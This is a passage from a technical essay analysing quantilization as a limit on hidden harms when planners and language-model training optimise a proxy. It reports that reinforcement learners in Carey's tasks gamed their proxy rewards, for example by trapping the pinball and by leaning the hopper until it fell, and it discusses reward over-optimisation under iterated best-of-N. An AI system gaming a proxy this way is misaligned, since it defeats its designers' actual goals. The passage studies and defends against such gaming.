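If several plans tie at the threshold, they share whatever probability is left over. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that even these plans never become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. Since $C$ is non-negative, the bound follows in one line:

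$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C] = \int Q(u)\, C(u)\, du \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\int \pi_0(u)\, C(u)\, du = \frac{k}{q}.$$

If a careful driver scrapes the car on one trip in 10,000, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ that uses this driver as its reference scrapes it on at most one trip in 1,000. The proof does not depend on the form of $C$, so we don't need to know which harms the proxy omits, only that they are rare or mild, on average, under the reference.

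The bound holds with equality when all the harmful plans are in the top fraction. This happens when the harm is a side effect of doing well on the proxy, as with a car that saves time by passing too close to cyclists.

### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal, and Carey restates the result. Let $p$ be any distribution over plans, and let $M$ be its largest density ratio to $\pi_0$. Suppose all the hidden cost falls on the plan $u^*$ where the ratio is largest, with $C(u^*) = k/\pi_0(u^*)$ and zero cost elsewhere. The expected hidden cost is then $k$ under the reference and $Mk$ under $p$. Nothing known about the reference rules this case out, so $Mk$ is the lowest bound that can be guaranteed for $p$.

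Among all distributions with density ratio at most $1/q$, the quantilizer has the lowest expected proxy cost $J$, because it gives the best plans as much probability as the limit allows and gives the others none. No rule with the same guarantee can therefore have a lower expected $J$.

A distribution that gives some probability to plans outside the reference has no guarantee, since those plans could be arbitrarily harmful without affecting $k$.

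Lowering $q$ improves the expected proxy cost $J$ but raises $k/q$, the limit on hidden cost. On the linear slope $J = -u$ with a standard normal reference, going from $q = 1/10$ to $q = 1/100$ lowers the expected proxy cost by 0.91 and raises the limit on hidden cost tenfold. Among the four fractions tabulated for CEM, the guaranteed total is best at $q = 1/30$ if $k$ is 0.01 in the same units, and at $q = 1/10$ if $k$ is 0.1. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their own environment, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) worry that, in practice, lowering $q$ will seem to improve performance while the risk grows unseen until the system fails, possibly all at once.

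Carey also asks what happens when the proxy omits benefits as well as harms, so that $C$ can be negative. There are three cases.

- If the omitted benefit of any plan is at most $c$, the expected hidden cost is at most $k/q + (1-q)c/q$. For $q = 0.1$ that is $10k + 9c$. The reference may have a low average only because good side effects offset bad ones, and selection can discard the good ones while keeping the bad.
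- If harm is at most $c$ but benefits have no limit, a quantilizer is never the best choice. All the plans it keeps could carry the full harm $c$, with the compensating benefits among the plans it discards. A pure optimiser has the same worst-case harm and a better proxy score, and copying the reference keeps the harm at $k$. One of these two has the best guarantee.
- If neither harms nor benefits have a limit, only copying the reference has any guarantee.

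According to MIRI, a related weakness is that Taylor's quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences, because $k$ is then large even before any selection.

### Carey's three tasks

Carey tested quantilizers on three modified control tasks and games in which the proxy reward differs from the performance the designer wants. In Mountain Car-RR, a car should reach a finish line as soon as possible, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper-RR, a simulated one-legged robot should stay up and travel forward, but the proxy is the average forward lean of its ankle. In Video Pinball-RR, the proxy is the ordinary game score, while true performance also subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick that scores points indefinitely.

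People supplied the demonstrations. Carey ranked each set by the proxy, kept the top fraction, and trained a neural network to imitate it. Carey compared this method with imitating all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning on the proxy.

| Task | Demonstrations | Omitted benefits limited? | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR | 901 | no | somewhat worse |
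| Hopper-RR | 3,835 | no | clearly better at $q = 0.01$, little different at larger $q$ |
| Video Pinball-RR | 380 | yes | somewhat worse |

All three reinforcement learners gamed the proxy. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without crossing the line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learners in every task. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, but it outperformed imitation only in Hopper-RR.

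The pattern is also the reverse of what the theory predicts. The guarantee applies only in Video Pinball-RR, because the penalty there can only lower the score, but the one clear gain came in another task. Carey says practice may depart from theory because the agents see only samples from the reference and the trained network only approximates the selected distribution.

At $q = 0.01$, the networks had few samples to learn from, with about four games for pinball, 38 attempts for the hopper and nine for the car. In pinball, smaller values of $q$ did not consistently raise the proxy score, so the networks probably failed to reproduce the games they were trained on. The hopper network predicted a movement of −1, 0 or 1 for each joint, but the robot executed the average of the predicted distribution instead of a draw from it. That average can be a movement that no demonstrator made, and the bound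 does not cover it.

With five random seeds per method and one dataset per task, these experiments support the modest claim that imitating good demonstrations is less prone to gaming than optimising a bad proxy. They do not test the factor $1/q$. Doing so would require measuring hidden cost under both the reference distribution and the selected distribution.

### The argument that planners inherit the bound

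CEM's selection of elites closely resembles quantilization. Carey notes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch rediscovered quantilization in 2017 as a way to plan with a learned world model, but did not analyse in much detail why it works. If ordinary CEM qualified as quantilization, many robots would already have the guarantee. However, GreaterWrong's reference page *Quantilization* calls quantilizers more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

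The argument that a sampling planner inherits the bound needs four premises:

1. Selection makes no plan more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was.
2. The reference distribution has low expected hidden cost.
3. The planner executes a random draw from the selected distribution.
4. The reference stays fixed.

The premise that the reference is fixed holds by definition within a single update and is in doubt only when updates are repeated. The other three premises can fail within a single update.

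### Selection before and after the refit

CEM's elites satisfy the limit of $1/q$, and they do so even for a finite batch. The following argument is derived here. Suppose the planner draws $N$ candidates from $\pi$ and executes one of the $qN$ elites at random. Its expected hidden cost is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{qN}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{elites}} C(u^{(i)})\right] \;\le\; \frac{1}{qN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[C(u^{(i)})\big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]}{q}.$$

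The inequality holds because the discarded candidates have non-negative hidden costs, so adding them back cannot lower the total. This is true however the planner ranked the candidates and however accurate its model was. Executing only the best candidate is the case $qN = 1$, where the limit becomes $N$ times the hidden cost of the reference.

MPPI's weights give a similar bound. If the planner executes candidate $i$ with probability $w_i$, and no weight exceeds $w_{\max}$, its expected hidden cost is at most $N w_{\max}$ times that of the sampling distribution. With 1,000 candidates and no weight above one percent, this factor is 10. For the exact reweighted distribution, the density ratio $e^{-J/\tau}/Z$ is at most $e^{R/\tau}$, where $R$ is the range of the proxy cost. If proxy costs range from 10 to 14 and the temperature is 4, this bound is 2.7. Steep cost functions can make $R$ 64 times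 the temperature, which raises the bound to about $6 \times 10^{27}$ and leaves the batch size as the only useful limit on expected hidden cost.

Neither limit holds after the refit, and in the worst case no multiple of the old expected hidden cost bounds the new one. For example, if a single control $u$ has a standard normal distribution and the hidden cost is $C(u) = e^{u^2/2}/(1+u^2)$, the expected hidden cost is about 1.25. Moving the mean by any nonzero amount, with the standard deviation unchanged, makes it infinite.

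Such a cost function is artificial, but it shows why a guarantee for Gaussians can limit only the probability of a harmful event, not the expected size of an unlimited harm. Suppose an event has probability $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ under the old Gaussian, the same as a steering control more than five standard deviations to the right of the mean. If the Gaussian moves by $h$ standard deviations and keeps its width, the event's new probability is at most the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $5 - h$. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that the worst event is the one farthest out in the direction of the move.

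### A KL limit compared with a density-ratio limit

The refit preserves CEM's KL limit, which is $\log 10$ for $q = 0.1$. For rare events, this limit is a much weaker guarantee than a density ratio of at most 10.

Let the event have probability $a$ under the reference and $p_E$ under the new distribution. Lumping all plans into two groups, those in the event and those outside it, cannot increase the KL divergence. A limit of $\log 10$ therefore requires

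$$p_E \log\frac{p_E}{a} + (1-p_E)\log\frac{1-p_E}{1-a} \;\le\; \log 10.$$

For $a = 2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, this allows $p_E$ to be as high as 0.185. A distribution reaches that value by multiplying the probability of every plan in the event by the same factor, about 640,000, and scaling down the probabilities of the rest.

| Where the executed plan comes from | Highest possible probability of the event |
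|---|---|
| The reference | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| A random elite, $q = 0.1$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Same-width Gaussian moved by 0.5 standard deviations | $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Same-width Gaussian moved by 1.755, the longest CEM step at $q = 0.1$ | $5.9 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Same-width Gaussian with KL divergence $\log 10$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Any distribution with KL divergence $\log 10$ | 0.185 |

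The Gaussian rows show that the shape of the distribution provides protection that the KL limit alone does not. A short MPPI step of half a standard deviation does about as well as a quantilizer on this event, and a full CEM step does 200 times worse. A Gaussian that widens can come closer to the last row. With the old mean and 2.76 times the old standard deviation, it also has a KL divergence of $\log 10$, and it puts 3.5 percent of its probability more than five old standard deviations above that mean.

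Making the event rarer hardly helps under a KL limit. A limit of $\log 10$ allows a one-in-a-thousand event to reach a probability of 0.43, and a one-in-a-trillion event to reach 0.095. Limiting the density ratio to 10 allows only one in a hundred and one in a hundred billion, respectively. The probability allowed under the KL limit shrinks only with the logarithm of the event's rarity, so the limit does not protect against a harm whose severity grows faster than that.

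How much this matters depends on the tail of the hidden cost. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a related result about Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The paper shows that the law depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure. When that tail is long, optimising the measure can work against the goal.

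The same division holds for KL limits, as a short argument derived here shows. Mix a small share $\varepsilon$ of plans with $C > t$ into the reference, leaving the rest as it was. Because KL divergence is convex, the mixture's divergence from the reference is at most $\varepsilon \log(1/\Pr(C > t))$, while its expected hidden cost is at least $\varepsilon t$. Setting the divergence limit to $\delta$ gives

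$$\mathbb{E}[C] \;\ge\; \frac{\delta\, t}{\log\big(1/\Pr(C > t)\big)}.$$

If the tail is heavier than exponential, the right side grows without limit as $t$ increases, however small $\delta$ is. Suppose $\Pr(C > t) = 1/t^2$ for $t \ge 1$, so the expected hidden cost under the reference is 2. A distribution within a KL divergence of 0.5 of the reference can then give a probability of 1.8 percent to plans with a hidden cost above one million, which raises the expected hidden cost above 18,000. If the density ratio is instead limited to 10, the expected hidden cost is at most 20.

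With a light tail, a KL limit works well. Applying the identity behind the MPPI update to $-C$ instead of $J$ gives, for any $s > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[C] \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_0) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{sC}]}{s}.$$

If the hidden cost has an exponential distribution with mean 1 under the reference, a KL divergence of $\log 10$ cannot raise its mean above 4.9. The density-ratio bound alone would give 10. A KL limit is therefore reliable if harms are known to have light tails, but that is a strong assumption about a harm that nobody has specified.

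A KL penalty has the same weakness when the heavy tail is in the proxy's own error, for example when a learned model occasionally predicts an implausibly good outcome. The planner can then raise predicted reward without limit for a tiny KL penalty by slightly raising the probability of the plans with the largest errors, and the true cost need not improve. A proxy cost with a finite range rules this out, because the density ratio is then at most $e^{R/\tau}$.

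### Where a trusted reference would come from

The factor $1/q$ multiplies the hidden cost of the reference, so a reference with a high hidden cost gives a weak guarantee. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which extends quantilizers to decisions made over many steps, describes the reference as marking out the domain in which the proxy is well behaved, and suggests human choices as an example. Demski and Garrabrant's version of the bound also requires confidence that the proxy's average error is low under the starting distribution. They ask where such distributions come from and how anyone would estimate the error.

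Estimating the reference's expected harm from data takes many samples. If 1,000 independent draws from a reference cause no harm, one can be 95 percent confident that the probability of harm is below about 0.3 percent. Selection with $q = 0.1$ raises this bound to 3 percent, and $q = 0.01$ raises it to 30 percent. Seeing no harm in the draws limits how often harm is likely to occur, but not how severe it could be.

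A planner's sampling distribution has no such record, because it is centred on the last plan, which the planner chose for its low $J$. Suppose a car's last plan passes a cyclist with a clearance of 1.2 metres, the candidates' clearances are normally distributed around that with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and any clearance under one metre is dangerous. About 2.3 percent of the candidates are then dangerous. If passing closer saves time and the proxy has no term for cyclists, CEM with $q = 0.1$ keeps the tenth of the candidates that pass closest. About 23 percent of those are dangerous, which is $1/q$ times the original share and the most the guarantee allows. If the last plan already passed at one metre, half the candidates are dangerous, and the upper bound on the probability of danger is 5, which rules nothing out. The same is true for any harm that either happens or doesn't, once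 the reference distribution causes it with probability $q$ or more.

Randomness alone does not make noise trustworthy. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) consider a Pac-Man agent that picks one of three final outcomes at random. Two of them require avoiding a nearby ghost, so the agent usually stays alive, which they treat as a simple case of keeping power. They distinguish this from moving at random, just as driving to a random destination differs from turning the steering wheel at random. A sampling planner adds random movements to a plan that already has a destination, so most of its candidates share that destination and any harm along the way.

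The importance of the reference also answers a general objection to quantilizers, which is that a quantilizer is merely an optimiser that can output at most $\log_2(1/q)$ bits (3.3 bits for $q = 0.1$ and about 10 for $q = 0.001$). Fewer than $2^{n+1}$ strategies can be written in $n$ bits, so the best of them makes up at least a fraction $2^{-(n+1)}$ of the total, and a quantilizer with that $q$ does at least as well as an optimiser limited to $n$ bits. Conversely, if a pseudo-random generator produces a numbered list of strategies, the first few multiples of $2^n$ entries almost certainly include one in the top $2^{-n}$, and writing down its number takes about $n$ bits. An optimiser that can output slightly more than $n$ bits can therefore match a quantilizer with $q = 2^{-n}$. According to the objection, if limiting an AI system's output is not a sufficient safeguard, neither is quantilization.

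Both halves of the argument compare how well the two agents achieve a goal, not their hidden costs. A 10-bit message can be disastrous if the sender may choose what it stands for, such as a short program that starts something much larger. If the same 10 bits can only pick one of 1,024 plans drawn from a trusted reference, the argument for finite batches applies, and the expected hidden cost is at most 1,024 times that of the reference. The quantilizer's safety therefore comes from choosing among plans drawn from that reference, and the limit on bits only bounds how much the choice can multiply the reference's expected hidden cost.

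The objection is therefore stronger against CEM than against a quantilizer with a good reference distribution. One round of CEM with $q = 0.1$ applies only 3.3 bits of selection, but nobody has checked the list it selects from.

### A draw from the elites or their mean

Most planners act on the mean plan instead of a random draw. A continuous distribution gives any single plan a probability of zero, so the density ratio for that plan is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. Carey makes the same point about algorithms that choose the one action with the best weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to demonstrations. Penalising unusual actions does not help if the agent always takes the same one.

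Suppose a thin post stands straight ahead of the car. The candidates' steering controls have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the car hits the post if the control is within 0.05 of zero, which happens for 4 percent of candidates. The proxy heavily penalises hitting the post and otherwise scores smaller steering controls better. From 300 candidates, CEM keeps 30 elites, all of which narrowly miss the post, about half on each side. The quantilizer bound limits a random elite's probability of collision to 40 percent, and the actual probability is zero. But the mean of the elites hits the post about 98 percent of the time, even though $J$ fully accounts for the collision and every elite avoids it.

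Executing the best candidate from a single batch avoids this failure, but raises the limit on hidden cost from $1/q$ to $N$ times the reference's. With $N = 300$ candidates and $q = 0.1$, the limit rises from 10 to 300 times. Planners that sample from the final Gaussian, such as TD-MPC2, execute a random draw from the refitted distribution, whose density ratio to the reference may have no limit.

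Executing a random elite would satisfy the premise and be easy to program. On tasks where the proxy cost is linear, a random elite does as well on average as the mean of the elites, but it does worse where the proxy cost is bowl-shaped, because averaging cancels the elites' scatter around the bottom. Random draws would also make the steering less smooth, which is a practical reason to prefer the mean.

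Adding noise to the mean restores a finite limit. If the executed control has a mean $h$ old standard deviations from the old mean, and noise with a fraction $s < 1$ of the old width, its largest density ratio to the old distribution is

$$\frac{1}{s}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{h^2}{2(1-s^2)}\right),$$

as a short calculation with two Gaussian densities shows. For a step of $h = 0.5$ and noise a tenth as wide as the search, the factor is 11. The random errors of a car's servos supply some noise of this kind without any programming. With two controls, steering and throttle, and the same total step, the factor is about 110, since each control contributes its own $1/s$.

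## What happens to the bound over repeated updates

A sampling planner replaces its reference after every update. The factor $1/q$ compares the newest distribution with the one just before it, but a safety guarantee must compare it with a distribution that someone checked before planning began. The gap between the two comparisons grows with each update, and much faster when the planner refits a Gaussian.

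### Repeated selection without a refit

Suppose the planner starts from a trusted distribution $\pi_0$ and keeps exactly the best fraction $q$ of it, as a quantilizer does. The surviving plans have density $\pi_0/q$. If it then keeps the best fraction $q$ of the survivors, what remains had probability $q^2$ under $\pi_0$ and now has density $\pi_0/q^2$. After $K$ rounds the density is $\pi_0/q^K$ on the best $q^K$ of the reference and zero elsewhere. The result is a quantilizer with fraction $q^K$, so

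$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le \frac{k}{q^K},$$

where $k$ is again the expected hidden cost under $\pi_0$. For $q = 0.1$ and three rounds, the factor is 1,000.

The limit of $1/q^K$ still holds when the proxy changes between rounds, as it does whenever the planner observes a new state, because each round multiplies a density by at most $1/q$. The survivors are then no longer the top of any single ranking. Similarly, $K$ updates of MPPI without a refit are equivalent to one update at temperature $\tau/K$, so the density ratio can reach $e^{KR/\tau}$ for a cost with range $R$.

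Work on language models uses the same arithmetic. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a model writes $N$ responses and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. *BOND* (2024) trains a model to produce such responses in a single attempt, then repeats the training starting from the improved model. It states informally that $M$ rounds of best-of-$N$ equal one round of best-of-$N^M$ from the original model. If one response falls below a given score with probability $F$, the best of $N$ does so with probability $F^N$, because all $N$ must fall below it. Each further round raises this probability to the power $N$ again. After $M$ rounds, no response is more than $N^M$ times as likely as it was under the original model.

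*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) recommends repeating the update because one round makes the model only as good as best-of-$N$ of the original. In a summarisation experiment with *BOND*, rewards levelled off after a single round with $N$ = 4, 8 or 16. When the starting point moved every 1,000 training steps, both the rewards and the divergence from the original model kept rising. The paper notes that a large $N$ eventually over-optimises the reward, and describes not having to choose $N$ in advance as an advantage of iterating. For a quantilizer's guarantee this is a drawback, because $N$ capped the density ratio and the cap now depends on the length of training.

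With the typical settings quoted earlier for a learned model (300 candidates, 10 elites and 15 inner iterations), the factor $1/q^K$ is $30^{15}$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{22}$. But the planner scores only 4,500 plans in total. If it drew them all from the original reference and executed the best one, its expected hidden cost would be at most 4,500 times that of the reference.

### Three refits and a rare harm

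The refit can raise the probability of harm by more than a factor of $1/q^K$. In a simple example, a single control $u$ starts with distribution $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ and has proxy cost $J = -u$, and harm occurs when $u$ exceeds 5. At each update, the planner keeps the best tenth of the samples, refits the mean and holds the standard deviation at 1. The table gives the probability that a draw from the sampling distribution is harmful.

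| Updates | Mean after refit | Harm with refits | Harm with exact selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 1 | 1.75 | $5.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 2 | 3.51 | 0.07 | $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 3 | 5.26 | 0.60 | $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$ |

After three updates, the refitted planner is about 2,000 times as likely as exact selection to draw a harmful control. A planner that executes the mean causes no harm after two updates but is certain to cause harm after three.

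Exact selection only removes plans, so it can raise the probability of harmful controls by at most a factor of ten per round. It takes seven rounds for every surviving control to be above 5. Refitting also creates plans, because each new Gaussian extends well past the elites it was fitted to, and the next round selects from the part that extends furthest.

An argument derived here shows that the slope is the worst case for this kind of planner. At $q = 0.1$, one update can move the mean by at most 1.755 standard deviations, whatever the cost function, so three updates can move it by at most 5.26. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, an event that starts with probability $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ therefore cannot reach a probability above those in the table, for any cost function and any number of controls in the plan.

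Keeping a larger fraction of the samples in each round does not limit the total movement if the planner runs more rounds to match. One round that keeps the best thousandth moves the mean by 3.37 standard deviations on the slope. Three rounds that each keep a tenth move it by 5.26, and thirty rounds that each keep 79 percent move it by 10.8. All three schedules have the same factor of 1,000 under exact selection. With refits, the schedule with the smallest individual steps moves the mean furthest because it has the most rounds in which refitting can restore the tail.

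### A width that shrinks and then resets

Ordinary CEM also refits the Gaussian's width, which seems protective within one planning call. After three inner iterations on the same slope, a control of 5 is about 32 standard deviations from the mean, so the final Gaussian almost never produces one.

The protection ends if the planner resets the width when it replans, as Pinneri and colleagues' planner does. Consider one future moment that stays inside the planning window for two successive calls:

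| Stage | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of first call | 0 | 1 | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| End of first call | 2.77 | 0.07 | practically 0 |
| Start of second call | 2.77 | 1 | 0.013 |
| Second call, one update | 4.53 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| End of second call | 5.55 | 0.07 | practically 1 |

The first call's final distribution looks safer than the reference when viewed alone. The reset raises the probability of harm to 1.3 percent before the second call selects anything, because the wide Gaussian is now centered on a mean that earlier selection produced. The second call then shifts the distribution the rest of the way. A narrow distribution at the end of a call is therefore weak evidence of where the next call can go.

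### Small steps in one direction

A designer might try to keep control of the total by making each step small. For Gaussians with a fixed covariance, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between the means, and squared distances do not add up the way distances do. Let $v_i$ be the $i$-th move, measured in standard deviations, and let each move have divergence $\varepsilon$, so that its length is $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. After $n$ moves the divergence from the start is

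$$\tfrac12 \Big\| \sum_{i=1}^n v_i \Big\|^2 = n\varepsilon + \sum_{i<j} v_i \cdot v_j.$$

If all the moves point the same way, each of the $n(n-1)/2$ products equals $2\varepsilon$, and the total is

$$n\varepsilon + n(n-1)\varepsilon = n^2\varepsilon.$$

Moves at right angles to one another give $n\varepsilon$, and moves that alternate back and forth nearly cancel.

For a Gaussian of fixed width, the limit of 0.02 from the earlier trust-region example lets each update move the mean by at most 0.2 standard deviations. Twenty-five updates of that size in the positive direction move it by 5 standard deviations. The divergence from the starting distribution is then 12.5, and the probability of a control more than 5 standard deviations above the starting mean is one half. Adding up the 25 individual divergences gives only 0.5, which would correspond to a shift of one standard deviation and a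 probability of about $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

Under exact selection, divergence grows linearly rather than quadratically. After $K$ rounds the result is a quantilizer with fraction $q^K$, so its divergence is $K\log(1/q)$. At $q = 0.1$ that gives 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9 for the first three rounds, while the refitted planner reaches 1.5, 6.2 and 13.9. The refitted planner is closer to its starting point than exact selection after the first update, but further from it after every later update. *BOND* reports a roughly linear rise in divergence when training a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, which resembles exact selection, though a trained network only approximates its target distribution.

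### How many updates stand behind an executed control

The maximum number of updates in a running planner depends on what fills the last slot of the plan after each shift.

If the planner fills the end of the shifted plan with a fixed default, each control goes through at most $HK$ updates before it is executed, where $H$ is the planning horizon and $K$ is the number of updates per control step. The first controls after start-up go through fewer because the whole plan starts from the default: $K$ for the first, $2K$ for the second, and so on up to $HK$.

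With the 90 updates counted earlier for $H = 30$ and $K = 3$, the limit for exact selection at $q = 0.1$ becomes $10^{90}$, which is too large to guarantee anything. To hold the limit to 1,000 over 90 updates, the planner would have to keep the best 93 percent of the distribution in each update, so it would barely be selecting.

A planner that copies the neighbouring control into the last slot has no fixed starting point after the first plan. The copied control already carries the effects of all earlier updates, so at replanning step $t$, every control in the plan is the result of $tK$ updates to the initial plan.

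Williams and colleagues report that their car replans 40 times per second, with a horizon of 100 steps and one update each time. With a fixed default, any control has gone through at most 100 updates. With copying, the chain is 24,000 updates long after ten minutes of driving.

Other schedules change the number of updates behind each control. The boat controller replans several times between shifts, which multiplies $HK$ by the number of replans per shift. A planner that executes several controls before replanning divides $HK$ by the number it executes. A planner that starts every search from the same Gaussian has only $K$ updates behind each control, so exact selection would keep its factor at $1/q^K$ however long it runs. These counts measure how many times the plan could have moved and don't show whether it moved.

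### What limits the drift

Fazlyab and colleagues prove that exact MPPI updates on a fixed cost approach a stationary point, where the reweighted plans average to the nominal plan, so another update doesn't change it. They also show that the smallest squared gradient among the first $K$ iterations shrinks at least as fast as $1/K$. They suggest stopping when the gradient falls below a threshold, since further iterations would hardly change the plan. On their linear test problem, they ran 20,000 inner iterations.

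The same reasoning limits the total distance, as derived here. Each exact MPPI update lowers the free energy $F$ by at least $\tfrac{\tau}{2}\|\mu' - \mu\|^2$. If the proxy cost has range $R$, then $F$ can fall by at most $R$ altogether, so the squared steps add up to at most $2R/\tau$. A path of $K$ steps with that sum of squares is longest when the steps are equal and point the same way, which gives

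$$\|\mu_K - \mu_0\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2KR}{\tau}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{KL} \le \frac{KR}{\tau}.$$

For $R = \tau$, ninety updates can move the plan at most 13.4 standard deviations, whereas multiplying the single-step limit by 90 gives 45. The divergence therefore cannot keep growing quadratically on a fixed, bounded cost. Full-length steps use up the available decrease in $F$, so later steps have to be shorter.

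When the planner replans from a new state, the cost function and the free energy change, so the shifted plan may again be far from the minimum of the free energy. The limit of $\sqrt{2KR/\tau}$ therefore applies to each planning call separately.

Wagener and colleagues measure how well a planner copes with these changes by its dynamic regret. At each replanning step they take the loss of the shifted plan and subtract the lowest loss available in the new state, and then they sum these gaps over time:

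$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \ell_t(\tilde\theta_t) - \min_\theta \ell_t(\theta) \Big).$$

Known results for this type of update relate the regret to how far each optimal plan departs from the shifted version of the one before. A planner with low regret produces plans that score nearly as well as the best plan for each state on the objective it optimises. Wagener and colleagues add that low regret does not directly imply good performance on the real system, because that depends on the horizon and the model's accuracy.

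Changing costs can also make the steps partly cancel. On a winding road, the cost favors steering left in one bend and right in the next. If successive moves point in unrelated directions, the products in the formula above average to zero and the expected divergence grows as $n\varepsilon$. But a side effect that always improves the proxy score moves the plan in the same direction every time. For example, if passing closer to cyclists saves time, the cost favors moving closer on every pass.

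Physical limits on the controls set an absolute boundary. Fazlyab and colleagues assume a bounded set of permitted plans and give every other plan zero weight, so the new mean is an average of permitted plans and stays within the smallest convex region that contains them all. For example, the planner never turns a steering wheel past its stop.

MPPI's constant sampling noise imposes a different kind of limit, because it makes narrow optima less attractive. The free energy shows how much less, in a calculation derived here. Suppose the cost is zero everywhere except in a small region where it is $-D$, and a share $p$ of the candidates falls into that region when the plan is centred on it. Then

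$$F = -\tau\log\big(1 + p\,(e^{D/\tau} - 1)\big).$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $D = 2\tau$, the free energy at the centre is only $-0.06\tau$. A valley a quarter as deep, but wide enough to contain nearly all the candidates, has a free energy of $-0.5\tau$, so the planner favours it. This can keep a planner away from a small error in a learned model that makes a few plans look implausibly good. However, the reduction in depth is at most $\tau\log(1/p)$. When $D$ is large, $F$ is about $-(D - \tau\log(1/p))$, so a region that catches one candidate in a hundred loses only $4.6\tau$ of its depth. At $D = 10\tau$ its free energy is $-5.4\tau$, far below that of the shallow valley. In CEM, even this reduction disappears as the sampling width shrinks within a planning call.

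All of these limits are facts about $J$, and they don't bound the hidden cost $C$. Two worlds could share a model and a proxy while the plans near the minimum of $J$ are harmless in one and injure someone in the other. The planner would compute the same weights, arrive at the same plans and satisfy the same limits on drift in both worlds, but reaching a stationary point quickly would be good in the first and bad in the second.

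In the earlier example of a car passing a cyclist, if the planner keeps the best tenth of candidates at each update with a fixed width, the mean clearance falls from 1.2 metres to 1.02 after one update and 0.85 after two. The share of candidates that pass dangerously close, at under one metre, rises from 2.3 percent to 40 percent and then 93 percent. Suppose the proxy's optimum is half a metre, because passing any closer would lose more time in swerving back than it saves. The drift then stops at half a metre, which is dangerously close but stable, since the minimum is broad and well within the limits of the steering.

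Repeated updates can help the planner avoid harms that its cost or constraints include. In the obstacle field that Fazlyab and colleagues used, going from one inner iteration to ten raised the sample acceptance rate from 0.75 to 0.80, because plans that violate a constraint get zero weight and more updates steer the search away from them. This mechanism doesn't apply to a harm that is absent from both the cost and the constraints.

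A moving reference would be acceptable if somebody measured the hidden cost of each new distribution, since the guarantee could then restart from the measured value. Real controllers update too quickly for this. Ruling out harm rates above about 0.3 percent takes 1,000 harmless draws, so a planner that updates 40 times a second would need 40,000 checked plans every second.

### Harm that builds up over a trajectory

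Hidden cost can accumulate even if the designer returns to the same trusted reference distribution before every decision, because the agent selects repeatedly. The density ratio of a whole sequence of actions is the product of the ratios of the individual choices. After $T$ decisions, each from the best fraction $q$, a particular sequence can be $1/q^T$ times as likely as under the reference.

Whether this matters depends on how the harm arises. Suppose a van makes 100 unrelated trips, and a careful driver would scrape it on one trip in 10,000. The expected number of scrapes is 0.01 for the driver and at most 0.1 for a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$. The bound is still a factor of 10 after 100 decisions, because the total hidden cost is a sum over trips and the bound applies to each trip separately. Taylor analysed this case as a series of independent games in which both the proxy and the hidden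 cost add up.

The factor multiplies when one choice leads to the next. Suppose a dangerous quarry lies after three successive turnings, and a careful driver takes each turning one time in a hundred, reaching the quarry once in a million trips. If all three turnings score well on the proxy, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ that selects afresh at each junction can take each of them one time in ten and reach the quarry once in a thousand trips. The factor is then $1/q^3$, or 1,000. The factor still multiplies when the hidden cost is added up step by step and attached to a single place, because the earlier choices change how often the car arrives there.

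One remedy is to select only once, by drawing a complete strategy from the reference and following it to the end. This restores the factor $1/q$ for any kind of harm but leaves little selection for each decision. A total factor of 10 spread evenly over 100 decisions means keeping the best 97.7 percent of options at each one.

The effects of moving references and long trajectories can also multiply. Under exact selection, a planner that returns to a fixed Gaussian before each search, runs three inner iterations and executes a selected draw has a factor of up to 1,000 per decision. For a harm that needs ten particular choices in a row, the factor can reach $10^{30}$.

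### Quantilal control

Quantilal control replaces the product of ratios with a single ratio of visit frequencies. It applies to a finite Markov decision process (MDP), which has finitely many states and actions and fixed probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. The proxy reward $R_p(s)$ and the hidden penalty $P(s) \ge 0$ depend on the current state and add up over time, with a discount that gives later steps less weight.

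Let $\sigma$ be a trusted reference policy and $\pi$ any other policy. Write $Z_\pi(s)$ for the discounted share of its time that $\pi$ spends in state $s$. If the hidden penalty averages at most 1 under $\sigma$, then

$$\sum_s Z_\pi(s)P(s) \;\le\; \max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)} \sum_s Z_\sigma(s)P(s) \;\le\; \max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}.$$

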